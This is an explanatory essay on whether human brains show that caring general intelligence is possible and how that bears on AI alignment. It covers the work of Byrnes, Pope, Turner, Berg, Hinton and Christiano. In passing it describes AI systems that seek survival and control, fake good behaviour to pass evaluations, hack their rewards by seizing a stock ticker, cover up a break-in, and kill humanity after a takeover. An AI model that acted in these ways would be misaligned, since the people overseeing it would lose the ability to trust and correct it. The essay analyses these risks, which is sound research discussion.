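# Human Brains as the Only Existence Proof of Prosocial General Intelligence

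## What the argument claims and the ideas it depends on

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence system want what its designers, or people in general, want it to want. Some alignment researchers think work on this problem should begin with the human brain. Humans are generally intelligent, and many also care about other people. Some care about animals that can do nothing for them in return. The researchers infer that something about human brains, and the way they develop, produces both general intelligence and care for others. When they first made this argument, nobody knew of anything else that produced both. They conclude that anyone who hopes to build a caring artificial intelligence should find out how the one working example works.

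Critics reply that natural selection "trained" humans to spread their genes but produced creatures who want other things. Their usual example is contraception. They also argue that human kindness depends on conditions that would not hold for an AI far more capable than the people around it, above all a rough equality of power.

### The terms

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across nearly all domains, as humans do. A chess program that beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else does not have it. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a survey of what neuroscience might offer AI safety, described humans as "the only known agents" that did. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Steven Byrnes (2026) warns against confusing general intelligence with "book smarts". His test case is founding a company and growing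 it over some years to a billion dollars of annual revenue without outside help, which takes charm and persistence as well as knowledge. An artificial system with general intelligence is an AGI (artificial general intelligence), and one far more capable than any human in nearly all domains is a superintelligence.

Prosocial means motivated to benefit others, at least partly for their own sake. The definition concerns motives, so good conduct alone does not meet it. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because a cheated customer might talk is being prudent, and would have no reason to stay honest if that risk disappeared. Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) makes the same point about AI: an AI that behaves well only for fear of getting caught will stop once it has a plan good enough to remove that fear. The argument does not require purely altruistic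 motives, so a nurse who cares about her patients and also likes her salary counts as prosocial.

Alignment has looser definitions than the one above. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, defines it as the challenge of ensuring that AI systems behave in ways that humans prefer. In the debate over brains, the word usually also covers what the system wants, since a system can behave well for years for reasons that later stop applying. Writers also differ on how high a standard alignment sets. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain that by "alignment is hard" they mean it is hard to get a superintelligence that does not kill literally everyone. An AI with an ordinary person's regard for strangers might meet that standard, provided the regard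 held up under great power. It could easily fail a higher standard, such as putting other people's wishes ahead of its own, which ordinary people manage only some of the time.

An existence proof is one real example, which shows that a thing is possible but not that it is common, easy or safe to copy. Suppose a gardener in a cold town has a lemon tree that fruits outdoors. The neighbours then know that lemons can grow there, but not how many earlier trees died, or whether this one survived because of its variety, the south-facing wall or the gardener's habit of wrapping the trunk before winter. A cutting planted in an open field may not survive the winter. Still, the neighbours can study the tree, which puts them well ahead of people who have only a theory of how to grow lemons.

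Mathematicians distinguish proofs that construct an object from proofs that only show one must exist. The brain doesn't fit either description well, because there are about eight billion human brains but nobody can write down how to construct one.

### Two processes that shaped human motives

Human motives come from both natural selection over many generations and learning within a single life. Much of the disagreement about the human example arises because people treat these two processes as one.

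Natural selection works on populations. Some gene variants lead their carriers to leave more copies of those variants than others do, and these variants become common over generations. Selection favors inclusive genetic fitness, which is the success of an organism's genes in spreading, counting the copies that relatives carry through shared descent. Suppose a rare variant leads a woman to have one child fewer and to help her sister raise three more children than the sister could have raised alone. The missing child would have had one chance in two of carrying the variant, and each extra niece or nephew has one chance in four. On average the variant loses half a copy and gains three quarters of one, so it spreads even though the woman has fewer children. Selection changes only which genes the next generation starts with and does not correct an animal during its life.

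The kind of learning within one lifetime at issue here requires a reward function, a rule that decides which events count as good or bad for the learner. In a program, engineers write this rule. For example, they might give a game-playing system plus one for a win and minus one for a loss, and training then makes the moves that led to wins more likely. In a person, on Byrnes's account, the reward function consists of inborn drives that make pain bad and eating when hungry good. He holds that every human desire, including compassion and the desire for justice, comes directly or indirectly from such drives. One of his reasons is that these learning algorithms do not develop motives out of nothing. If engineers set the reward of MuZero, a game-playing program, to zero at all times, it would produce random moves forever and never start pursuing justice. This example shows that a reward-driven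 learner needs a reward, but not that everything people value traces back to inborn rewards. Byrnes supports that larger claim partly with Hume's principle that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

The reward function links the two processes, because natural selection shaped the drives and the drives shape what each person learns to want. The drives do not reward survival or reproduction as such. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an Asterisk essay that builds on Byrnes's work, explains that those signals would arrive too late to be useful, after an animal had died or spent a lifetime failing to mate. Instead, the drives make food and warmth feel good, along with play and exploration, whose benefits come only later. The drives also vary with a species' way of life, so beavers may find it rewarding to pick up sticks. Byrnes calls the mostly inborn parts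 of the brain that supply reward signals, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the Steering Subsystem. He calls the parts that learn from those signals, chiefly the cortex, the Learning Subsystem.

In shard theory, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner view human values as many context-dependent influences on decisions. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, uses friendship to show how a crude reward could grow into an attachment. When someone sees a friend smile, the sight triggers a reward, and the brain strengthens whatever thoughts led up to it, perhaps the decision to visit or the idea of telling a joke. After enough of these episodes, the person has a lasting inclination to spend time with the friend, which becomes active when the friend is nearby. Nobody's genes describe this particular friend, so on this view the person inherits something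 simple, such as a liking for smiles, and learns the attachment to the friend from experience.

Researchers disagree about how much is inherited and how much is learned. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker hold that the mind comes with many specialised inborn mechanisms, whereas Byrnes thinks the cortex learns nearly everything from scratch. Humans are an example of prosocial general intelligence either way, but if the psychologists are right, an engineer would have to reproduce much more than a list of rewards. People also learn from other people's arguments. Yudkowsky and Soares think the Christian belief that all souls are equal before God played a real part in ending most slavery, which would make some of modern kindness a product of history as well as of brains.

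### Why selection favours a motive, and what the motive is

Selection favoured parental love because children with devoted parents survived more often, and those children carried their parents' genes. Parents love their children without calculating gene copies. Biologists call the evolutionary explanation of a behaviour its ultimate cause and the explanation within the individual its proximate cause. Both explanations of parental love are true, but the love can occur without the genetic benefit, as when adoptive parents feel the same love for a child who is not a close genetic relative.

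Kinship instincts could track genetic relatedness more closely than they do in humans. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who became good at mathematics before they lived in large groups, and whose kinship instincts therefore follow exact relatedness, 50 percent for one individual and 12.5 percent for another. Such aliens might form alliances by explicit agreement and never feel kinship with an outsider. Human affection is much less exact and extends to friends, strangers and dogs.

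Kindness that evolved by natural selection can still be sincere rather than disguised selfishness. The spread of a gene explains why a mother cares about her child, but it doesn't imply that she secretly wants grandchildren. Sincere kindness can still be conditional, though. If kindness benefited human ancestors mainly within the group, or mainly when others were watching, selection may have left people with real warmth that weakens outside those circumstances.

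The distinction also determines which process the human example illustrates. Critics who point to contraception compare AI training with natural selection, which favoured reproductive success but produced people who want other things. Defenders of the argument prefer to compare it with a single life, in which a reward function and ordinary experience fairly often produce an adult who cares about other people.

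### Three claims

People who cite the human brain in this debate may mean that caring general intelligence is possible, that brains are the best place to learn how it arises, or that an AI built on human social instincts would be safe. The same evidence can affect these claims very differently. For example, a massacre is strong evidence against the safety of an AI built on human social instincts, but no evidence that caring general intelligence is impossible.

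**Possibility.** One generally intelligent person who cares about someone else is enough to show that prosocial general intelligence is possible, at least for biological minds. Critics mostly accept that it is possible for machines too. Yudkowsky and Soares write that making AIs robustly want the right things does not seem theoretically impossible, given many decades of work and unlimited retries, but they object that researchers have neither. Byrnes argues that if humans can do things that lead to a good future, then sufficiently human-like AGIs probably can as well, and that if humans cannot, the outlook is hopeless whatever anyone builds. This inference from people to machines assumes that a computer can reproduce whatever in the brain matters for kindness, and the word "sufficiently" leaves open how close the resemblance has to be.

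**The best place to look.** The argument claims that studying brains is a better use of research effort than other approaches to alignment. In *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms*, Cameron Berg notes that many safety proposals leave the hard judgements to a human overseer, and that most people would object if the overseer were a psychopath. Berg concludes that their trust must rest on particular processes in ordinary human brains, and wants researchers to identify those processes and build a refined version into the machine.

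The claim could be false even though caring minds are possible. The brain may be too hard to decipher in time, or it may produce care using something that an AI lacks. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize the second problem. They guess that people wince when a stranger drops a rock on his toe because ancestral primates used their own brains as a template for predicting similar brains, and so felt some of the pain they imagined. An AI does not start with a human-like brain to use as a template. They add that a robot arm works without blood, so a machine need not do things the biological way. But engineers could leave out blood because they had another way to power an arm, and the two sides disagree about whether engineers have another way to produce care.

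**The safety of a copy.** Social instincts are inborn reactions that make some social situations rewarding or unpleasant. Learned social motives grow from them. The claim that an AI with human social instincts would be safe is by far the strongest of the three, and leading advocates of studying the brain reject it in that simple form. Mineault and colleagues expect a naive replica to reproduce human strengths but also human weaknesses, such as war and favouritism towards one's own family, party or race. Copying an admirable person such as Gandhi would not guarantee safety, since even identical twins can lead very different lives. Byrnes also warns against copying human instincts "slavishly". An AGI would not grow up in a human body, in a human culture or at human speed, so the same drives might produce different behaviour, and nobody wants an AGI with human drives for status or bloodshed.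 AE Studio, a software consultancy that announced an expansion of its alignment research in December 2023, wants to reverse-engineer human prosociality, but in the same passage calls it "unwise and unsafe" to replicate human social behaviour in all cases.

These writers propose an edited version of the human mind that keeps compassion and leaves out envy. It is not clear that these instincts can be separated. Berg himself suspects that a capacity to love one's neighbour may bring with it a capacity to hate the neighbour's killer. Even if they can be separated, the human example is evidence about minds that had envy and tempers, so the more designers change, the less that evidence applies to the result.

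## Who makes the argument, and how strong each version is

Advocates of the human example agree that we should study brains but disagree about what to do with the results. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope want an explanation of how people come to care about things. Cameron Berg and Steven Byrnes also want to build an edited version of the mechanism behind that caring into a machine. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, wants AI that cares for people as a mother cares for her baby, but admits that he doesn't know how to make it.

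### An explanation that must exist

*Shard Theory* (2022), by Pope, Turner and colleagues, is a series of essays on how people and AI systems form values. In the opening essay, Turner and Pope object to a common way of choosing research problems. One such problem concerned AIXI-tl, a mathematical model of an agent that is far too slow to run. Researchers wanted to know how it could go on valuing diamonds when its picture of the world changed, for instance when it learned that diamonds consist of atoms. Turner asked what evidence made this problem worth choosing. It may have no neat solution, and a solution may not help with any system that people actually build. He and Pope start somewhere else:

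1. Some people care about other people, animals or objects for their own sake.
2. Everything a brain does has causes, so an explanation of how these people came to care is "guaranteed-to-exist".
3. Nobody can give the same guarantee that an abstract problem about idealised agents has a useful answer.

Therefore, alignment researchers should study how people come to care before they turn to the abstract problems.

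Turner and Pope illustrate this with an alien who visits Earth and leaves behind trained "protein computers". Anyone who found machines that had learned to care about things would want to open them up and see how they worked, and humans are such machines, though no alien trained them. If humans prove too hard to understand for now, Turner wants to try again after every major advance in machine learning, because each one might make part of the problem easier.

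It is hard to dispute that human kindness has an explanation, but so does the weather in Lisbon on a particular day in 1850, and nobody could recover that explanation or use it to change the weather. The explanation of human kindness might be short and general, or it might be a very long list of developmental accidents. One reader also defended the formal work, arguing that researchers sometimes need any precise model to experiment with and that techniques for AIXI-tl might carry over to other designs.

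Another reader doubted that the idea was new. He thought many people had already considered how humans come to care about each other and had concluded that the mechanisms would not carry over to AGI. Turner answered that most of them had never identified a mechanism. "Humans are nice because they were selected to be nice" doesn't describe what happens inside a person. A mechanistic account would identify the reward circuits and the childhood experiences that activate them, and would explain why the brain strengthened one habit of thought over another. Turner said he could provide only parts of such an account.

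Pope compared the situation to bird flight. No bird can lift a ton, yet the aerodynamic principles that keep birds in the air also allow aircraft to lift hundreds of tons. Someone who had watched birds without understanding lift could not have said whether flight would scale. Similarly, Pope thinks, someone who can't explain why some humans care about each other can't say whether a similar process would work in a superintelligence. When a reader objected that AGI would not face the evolutionary pressures that made empathy useful, Pope replied that the Wright brothers did not have to re-evolve birds.

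The comparison with flight is a good reply to anyone who is sure that human kindness will not scale. It gives less reason to expect that kindness will scale, because lift turned out to follow general physical laws and nobody yet knows whether kindness has a similar basis. Aircraft were also easier to test, since a bad wing fails visibly, while an AI that only appears to care might pass every test its designers can think of.

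Pope and Turner's later essay on human values gives a stronger reason to begin with brains. They write that people have observed exactly one process that produces agents who care about each other, the one that occurs in human lives. A researcher with no other leads should study that process. But this reason weakens once someone finds a second process, and it doesn't show that the first would be easy to decipher.

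### The most caring person in a thousand

People differ enormously in how much they care about others. Critics often cite this as a reason not to use humans as a model, but Pope regards it as good news. In information theory, a choice that halves the field is one bit, so picking the most caring of four people takes two bits. Picking the most caring of 1,000 takes log₂ 1000, or about 9.97 bits.

Ten bits, the equivalent of only ten yes-or-no decisions, separate an ordinary person from someone most of us would find remarkable. Pope reasons that if whatever produces care in humans were already at its limit, people would hardly differ in how much they care, and that engineers should therefore be able to strengthen it further.

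It is unclear how much further caring could be increased. If caring follows a bell curve, the most caring of 1,000 people will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and finding that person takes about 10 bits of selection. Searching a million people takes about 20 bits but only raises the figure to 4.9, and searching all eight billion takes about 33 bits and raises it to 6.4. Because each additional bit of selection among existing people brings a smaller gain, Pope's hope depends on changing the mechanism itself. We can't tell from the variation among people how far that change could go. Human height also varies a good deal, but no adjustment to human growth would produce a person ten metres tall. However, breeders have produced dogs far smaller than any wolf, so the existing range is not always a limit.

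The calculation also assumes that someone can identify the most caring person. Suppose researchers use a test whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with real caring, where 1 would be a perfect test and 0 a useless one. The top scorer out of 1,000 will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average on the test, but the expected figure for real caring is half that, 1.6. About one person in 19 is at least that caring. Ten bits of selection on the test therefore give a little over four bits of selection for caring. With a correlation of 0.3, they would give fewer than three, and about one time in six the top scorer would care less than the average person does.

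Those figures rest on the generous assumption that the test's errors are random. Suppose instead that ten of the 1,000 people are manipulators who behave perfectly whenever they think someone is assessing them, and that one person is a real saint. Eleven people get full marks, and the researchers have one chance in eleven of choosing the saint. Testing a million people would not help, because the number of manipulators would rise in proportion to the number of saints. AI developers face a similar problem when they train a system on ratings of its behaviour, because training strengthens whatever earns a high rating. This may be the best argument for Pope's emphasis on mechanisms, since a researcher who knew how caring arises could check for its cause and rely less on the test.

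### Repeating the process

By 2023 Pope was defending a much bolder position. In an interview with Filan (2023), who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, he said that the best way to align an AI is to have it form its values, as far as possible, by the same process that forms them in humans. His reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Human values have important features that nobody has noticed or knows how to measure.
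2. Ordinary training can give an AI the features that designers know how to measure, and may miss the rest.
3. Repeating the process that produced a thing tends to reproduce features that the copyist never noticed.

Therefore, designers should repeat the process that produces human values.

Pope gives the example of copying a classical painting. A photograph captures the colours more exactly than any human copyist could, but it loses the texture of the brushwork and the smell of the paint. A hand-painted copy keeps at least some of these, which makes it the better copy in that respect if they turn out to matter. Pope worries that values have something like texture that designers would leave out because they had never thought of it.

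Filan pointed out that getting a good camera is much easier than learning to paint well. He also suggested that developers could find a general method for pulling an AI towards whatever people want. Nobody would then need a complete list of human values, because the people who hold them could still correct the system. Pope replied that he mildly doubted that such a method exists. Learning systems do not simply adopt the goal that their designers wrote down. GPT-4 learned by predicting text, but its goal in a conversation is not to predict text well.

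He also thinks AI developers are already more than halfway to repeating the human process. On his account, a brain learns mostly by predicting its next sensory inputs and to a lesser extent from reward, and language models learn in much the same way. If he is right, copying the process would take less new engineering than it might seem.

But the process also has unnoticed features. A copyist who uses acrylics instead of oils will get the smell wrong, and may not know that the choice mattered. Human children spend years small and dependent, in bodies that tire and hurt, among people who can refuse to play with them. Any or none of these conditions might be necessary for kindness. Pope's phrase "as much as is possible" leaves engineers to decide what to omit, but the reason for copying was that they don't know which features matter.

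### Copying what makes people trustworthy

Berg arrives at a similar proposal from the practice of AI safety. In a scheme called safety via debate, for instance, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner. *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* starts from the judge:

1. People trust the judge because of prosocial processes in ordinary human brains, which a psychopath would lack.
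2. Neuroscientists can increasingly describe these processes in exact, computational terms.

Therefore, researchers should work out the algorithms and put a refined version into AGI. Berg adds that success might remove the need for the human judge.

The psychopath example shows that prosocial motives are necessary for the job, but not that they are sufficient, and people have other reasons for putting a human in charge. A human judge knows what humans want, can be overruled or dismissed, and has only the power to pick a winner. Most people who would trust a neighbour to judge a debate would not give that neighbour permanent control of the world. One reader of the essay objected more bluntly, writing in effect that relying on a human overseer means nobody knows why they trust certain people, so everyone delegates the hard part to them. He also thought Berg underrated the 30 to 50 years an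 adult has spent being judged by others, negotiating with them and caring for them. Berg replied that young children, and even chimpanzees, help others without that experience, so it probably refines algorithms that were there from the start. The reader was not persuaded, since nobody proposes to let young children supervise an AI.

Berg anticipates the objection that human morality is too flawed to copy, and replies that people rely on human morality to make that objection. People notice that they are jealous or short-sighted and sometimes try to improve. He suspects that this ability to examine one's own values is the most important algorithm to find, because an AI that had it might catch mistakes its designers had copied by accident. Another reader agreed that reflection is valuable but doubted that it is special to humans. He expected any agent that cares about people in several ways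 to start reflecting on its values, and warned that agents who reflect in the same way can still end up with different values.

Berg gives two answers to critics who worry that human values would become dangerous in a superintelligence. The first is the orthogonality thesis, which says that an agent can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goals. The second is that intelligence and prosocial behaviour show no meaningful correlation among humans, apart from a weak positive one in some studies. Neither answer settles much. The orthogonality thesis implies that both kind and unkind superintelligences are possible. The same wish can also lead to very different acts when the agent has more options. A man who wants everyone to be happy can cheer up his friends, whereas a superintelligence with that wish could drug the population. The evidence on correlation comes from people,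 whose intelligence varies over a narrow range compared with the gap between humans and a superintelligence.

### Byrnes's two paths

Byrnes had set out a broader plan earlier in 2022, and Berg describes his own proposal as one part of it. Byrnes distinguishes two ways to build a safe brain-like AGI. Designers who choose "controlled AGI" decide what the system should want, such as designing a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects, and try to give it that goal more or less directly. Designers who choose "social-instinct AGI" work out the inborn drives behind human moral feeling, edit them, install them, and let the system's goals grow from experience. They would trust the result because they understood the process that led to it. His case for working on social instincts is as follows:

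1. Nobody knows whether controlled AGI is possible, and nature offers no existence proof of it.
2. Human social instincts, together with human experience, do sometimes produce good values.
3. Work on each approach is likely to help with the other.

Therefore, researchers should pursue both, with somewhat more optimism about social instincts.

Byrnes uses the human example carefully here, only as a reason to hedge. By 2026 he had become much more pessimistic about controlled AGI, and he defended the human route by arguing that if humans can reach a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs probably can too.

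The argument is weakest in its step from humans to human-like AGIs. The good results humans get come partly from their ability to outvote, sue and argue with each other. An AGI in sole control would face none of those checks, and Byrnes expects that one system may end up in that position. A mind quite unlike a human one might also handle well a future that humans would spoil, so his further claim that the outlook is hopeless if humans are not up to the task is hasty.

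Byrnes identifies the most important limit on the approach. If an AGI were within the human range in every respect, designers could predict its behaviour from how people behave. He calls this the easy and reliable kind of safety argument, but says it will not be available. An AGI's upbringing will be unlike a person's, and neuroscientists will probably understand only part of the circuitry, perhaps the 20 percent that accounts for 80 percent of social behaviour. Engineers might give the system ten times as many virtual neurons as a brain could hold. It may also run much faster. At 1,000 times human speed, 20 years of experience would take about a week, and real-time lessons with a human teacher would become the slowest part of training.

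Once the AGI leaves the human range in any of these ways, designers need a theory of how instincts and experience combine to form moral feeling, detailed enough to predict what happens when either one changes. Byrnes describes this theory as a textbook that nobody has written. The existence proof then supports the AGI much less, because pointing to kind people can't replace the missing theory, and designers who had the theory could use it to defend the AGI instead.

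Byrnes thinks good values require both instinct and experience. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving homes from birth, and these attempts have often ended in severe injuries. Good instincts do not guarantee good values either, since people from different cultures have held very different views about slavery and genocide. Byrnes would be surprised if jealousy and compassion depended on the same circuits, so designers may be able to weaken jealousy and strengthen compassion. But a sense of fairness might grow from the same inborn reactions as jealousy, in which case an AGI without jealousy might see nothing wrong with gross inequality.

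In 2026 he wrote that it would be quite surprising if the best plan for alignment turned out to be copying biology, and he hopes for a general theory in which humans are one special case. His current favourite plan is to build an AGI that enjoys working out the truth about the dangers of AI and telling people what it finds. He expects this plan to fail but prefers it because the others he can think of look worse.

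### Hinton's mother and baby

Hinton has brought the human example to a far larger audience than any of the alignment researchers. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, he predicted that smart AI systems would quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and gaining more control. He concluded that people should stop trying to dominate AI and give it something like a maternal instinct. His argument has four steps:

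1. AI will become more intelligent than people and will seek survival and control.
2. People will not be able to keep such a system in check by force.
3. The only known case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.
4. The baby succeeds because the mother has an instinct to care for it.

Geoffrey Hinton argues that developers should build AI that cares about people as a mother cares about her child. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said, according to Entrepreneur.

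A mother and baby are one of several cases in which the less intelligent party influences the more intelligent one. Managers direct scientists who are cleverer than they are, and many dogs can make their owners get up. Hinton presumably has a much larger gap in mind. The mother is a good example for a gap of that size because her care does not depend on anything the baby could do to her. She is a weaker example in other respects, because her instinct is mainly to care for her own child, and the child will one day be her equal.

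"Controlling" is also a strange word for what a baby does. A crying baby can wake its mother at night, but it has no say in whether she has it vaccinated. If AI cared for humanity in this way, people would be safe and loved but not in charge. Hinton seems to accept something close to this. He said in September 2026 that a very benevolent superintelligence would push people aside only when that was essential to its task, but that a much smarter system would often take control simply because "that's the way to get stuff done" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

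Some of Hinton's critics reject the comparison because they see AI as a tool for making predictions, and it would make little sense to speak of a tool's instincts. *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (TechNews, 2026) reports that Hinton's repeated call at the Sana AI Summit in New York in spring 2026 led to a dispute with cognitive scientists over whether AI is such a tool or a new kind of being. How the systems behave matters more than which label is right. Hinton points to the AI agents that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Researchers had told them to find a way to exploit a software flaw, and the agents worked out how to cooperate and then hid what they had done. A system that pursues a goal in this way can do so with or without regard for people. Hinton says such systems at present mainly care about achieving whatever goal they receive.

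In October 2026 Hinton took up the idea again at Starmus, a science festival in Tenerife. The Spanish news agency EFE opened its report, published as ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), by asking whether AI is like a tiger cub that will grow up and eat its owners, and whether a machine with a mother's concern might be the solution. According to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*, Hinton also questioned at the festival whether a protective drive would last in a system that could rewrite its own code, a difficulty that human mothers don't have.

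Turner answered a version of this worry in 2022, when a reader suggested that human values would not survive unlimited self-modification. Turner imagined having pills that could change his values in any direction, with a clear idea of what each would do. He asked whether the reader really expected him to take one that made him love killing. A mother would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to her child because she loves the child. By the same reasoning, an AI that cared about people would want to go on caring.

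This reply is fairly strong for deliberate changes, but the reader had a different danger in mind. He described an AI chief executive whose reward is the company's share price as shown on a ticker. While the system is weak, it can raise the number only by running the company well. Once it is powerful, it takes over the ticker. Its values were the same throughout, but its designers learn what they were only then. An AI mother might likewise have cared all along about hearing that its charges were content, and nobody would know until it had the power to make them say so.

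### Which claims each version supports

None of these writers doubts that caring general intelligence is possible. The versions differ in what they ask of the other two claims.

| Version | Brains are the best place to look | An AI built on human social instincts would be safe |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and Pope, 2022 | Yes, ahead of abstract formal problems | They make no such claim |
| Pope, 2023 | Yes, and developers should repeat the human process | It is the best available bet, with no guarantee |
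| Berg, 2022 | Yes, especially prosocial cognition | Possibly, if researchers refine the algorithms first |
| Byrnes, 2022 and 2026 | Brains are a good starting point, and a more general theory would be better | Not as a plain copy, and an edited version needs a theory that nobody has |
| Hinton, 2025 and 2026 | He names the goal and offers no research method | He calls AI with a maternal instinct the only good outcome, but doubts that the instinct would last |

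Turner and Pope's 2022 version is the hardest to refute, largely because it assumes so little. A critic would have to show that brains are too hard to decipher in time, or that some other approach has better prospects. Pope's later version and Berg's both also assume that engineers can tell which parts of a human life or brain they can leave out. Hinton's version assumes the most, because he has to show that a single maternal instinct, separated from the rest of the mother and given to a machine vastly more capable than the people in its care, would still work as it does for a baby.

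## What can be inferred from a single example

In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to infer more from the human case than that caring minds are possible. He was arguing online with Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about what a misaligned AI would do with people after taking control of the world. Soares and Yudkowsky expect such an AI to kill everyone, since it could use the matter and energy that people live on and would have no reason to spare them. Christiano objected to their near-certainty and put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at roughly 50%.

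Christiano defined kindness narrowly, as helping whatever weak agents happen to exist to get what they want. He measured it by the share of its resources that an agent would spend this way. He thought humanity would spend well over a millionth, while Soares and Yudkowsky seemed about 90 percent sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. By these estimates, humans, the only smart minds anyone had seen, were at least a million times kinder than the AI Soares and Yudkowsky were predicting, and Christiano wanted to know what made humans so unusual.

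### How little kindness would be enough

In a comment on an earlier essay by Soares, *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano converted these fractions into dollars. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he wrote that people would pay far more than that to treat fictional characters well or to respect gods they are fairly sure do not exist. A millionth is about $100 million a year, which a single large animal charity can spend.

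Fractions this small matter because an AI might give up very little by sparing people. Christiano guessed that killing everyone would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt reasons that keeping people alive would set an AI back mainly by delaying it. An AI expanding its industry at full speed might boil the oceans, so it would have to slow down while it moved people into shelters. He thinks the delay would probably last less than a month and lose the AI well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

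However, an agent that slightly prefers something won't necessarily spend a small share of its budget on it. One reader pointed out that someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents spends all her fruit money on peaches, not 1 percent of it on apples. Similarly, an AI that mildly preferred humanity to survive might still give that up for an extra galaxy. Greenblatt answered that he meant a real willingness to give up resources, which people do have. Even fairly utilitarian people, he argued, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. He is probably right about people, but the human example then has to support both the claim that an agent would have some concern for others and the claim that this concern would keep its share of the budget however rich the agent became.

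### Two hypotheses and one observation

Suppose a sceptic is nearly sure that kindness is a freak. She gives 99 percent credence to the hypothesis that it arises in one general intelligence in a million, and 1 percent to the hypothesis that it arises in half of them. She then examines one generally intelligent species and finds that it is kind. Bayes' rule tells her to multiply her starting odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses gave to what she found:

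(1 / 99) × (0.5 / 0.000001) = 500,000 / 99 ≈ 5,050

The odds are now about 5,000 to 1 that kindness is common. One observation can overturn a 99 percent conviction that kindness is a freak outcome, because the observation would have had only a one-in-a-million chance if that were true.

The same observation is much weaker evidence against a more moderate sceptic's view. Suppose she favours the hypothesis that kindness arises in 5 percent of general intelligences, and gives 1 percent credence to the hypothesis that it arises in half of them. The likelihood ratio is then only 10, and the observation raises that 1 percent to about 9 percent.

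The two hypotheses may seem chosen to produce this result, so suppose instead that she spreads her credence evenly over orders of magnitude. She thinks the true rate is as likely to lie between one in a million and one in 100,000 as between one in ten and certainty. Before looking at any species, she gives the first one about a 7 percent chance of being kind. If it is kind, she gives the next one a 50 percent chance, and her credence that the rate is below one in 1,000 drops from 50 percent to 0.1 percent.

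In Soares's paraphrase of Christiano's argument, someone who has seen kindness evolve once might start with about a 50 percent chance that the next type of mind will also be kind. They could argue that down to perhaps 10 percent by pointing to peculiarities of human history, but not to 0.1 percent. The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that humans are a fair draw from the set of general intelligences and that an AI is another draw from the same set.

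### Who is left to ask

A phone poll will overestimate average wealth in a country where only the rich have phones. The LessWrong forum's wiki entry *observation selection effect* uses this example to introduce a more awkward case, in which the property under study affects whether anyone exists to study it.

Kindness could be such a property. Suppose that only cooperative species build civilisations in which someone asks how common kindness is, and that cooperative species are always kind. Everyone who asks will then find that her own species is kind, whether kindness arises in half of all general intelligences or in one in a million. Both hypotheses give the observation a probability of 1, so the sceptic's credence stays at 1 percent.

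In slides about how easily intelligence evolves, Carl Shulman illustrates the problem with a puzzle. A burglar has to pick five locks in a row by trial and error within an hour, and you hear only about the burglars who succeed. A lock that usually takes ten hours and one that usually takes 1,000 will look much the same, because the successful burglars opened either one in about ten minutes. Likewise, intelligent observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their planet, however unlikely that was.

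The selection effect has to be very strict to cancel the human example completely. If unkind species sometimes build civilisations and ask the question too, then it matters how often they do so compared with kind ones. With the sceptic's original two hypotheses, the odds come out like this:

| Chance that an unkind species asks, compared with a kind one | Odds that kindness is common, after one kind species |
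|---|---|
| The same | About 5,000 to 1 in favour |
| 100 times smaller | About 100 to 1 in favour |
| 10,000 times smaller | About even |
| Zero | 99 to 1 against |

The last row also assumes a universe with so many intelligent species that somebody would ask the question even if kindness were a one-in-a-million accident. If only 100 such species have ever existed, the fact that anyone is asking is strong evidence that kindness is common. Some philosophers also accept the self-indication assumption, which gives a hypothesis more credence in proportion to the number of observers it predicts. Under that assumption, the odds return to 5,000 to 1 even in a vast universe.

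Civilisation probably doesn't filter out unkind species nearly that strictly. It requires cooperation among partners who can return a favour or punish a cheat, whereas the kindness Christiano describes is towards agents too weak to do either. A species that kept every contract and cared nothing for outsiders could presumably build cities and AI laboratories. Soares himself argues in *niceness is unnatural* that many other traits could have filled the role that niceness played for human ancestors. If so, plenty of unkind species could have reached the point of asking the question, and human kindness is real evidence. A critic who calls kindness dispensable therefore can't easily also claim that only kind species get to ask.

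### Whether humans hit the target

Christiano expected critics to accuse him of the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, named after a joke about a Texan who shoots at a barn, paints a bullseye around the hole and calls himself a sharpshooter. A species that loved art might make this mistake by picking that trait out of thousands only because it happened to have it, then concluding that every intelligent mind loves art.

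Christiano accepts that humans ask about art because they have it, but he denies that they ask about kindness because they are kind. Any species about to build a powerful AI has reason to wonder whether the AI will kill it, whether or not the species is kind. This seems right, so the human answer isn't worthless merely because it comes from humans.

Soares instead directs the charge at Christiano's definition of kindness. He can imagine that a general urge to grant weaker creatures their wishes arises fairly often. But Christiano needs a more specific habit of doing right by them in a way that seems reasonable to us, and Soares suspects that this definition is fitted to the human way of caring. He even doubts that humans meet it. He might spend $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into creatures who understood friendship. He guesses that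 people who met a young alien species would also try to teach it friendship rather than fulfil its desires. If humans always mix their own ideals into their help, then the only known example of kindness in Christiano's sense may not qualify.

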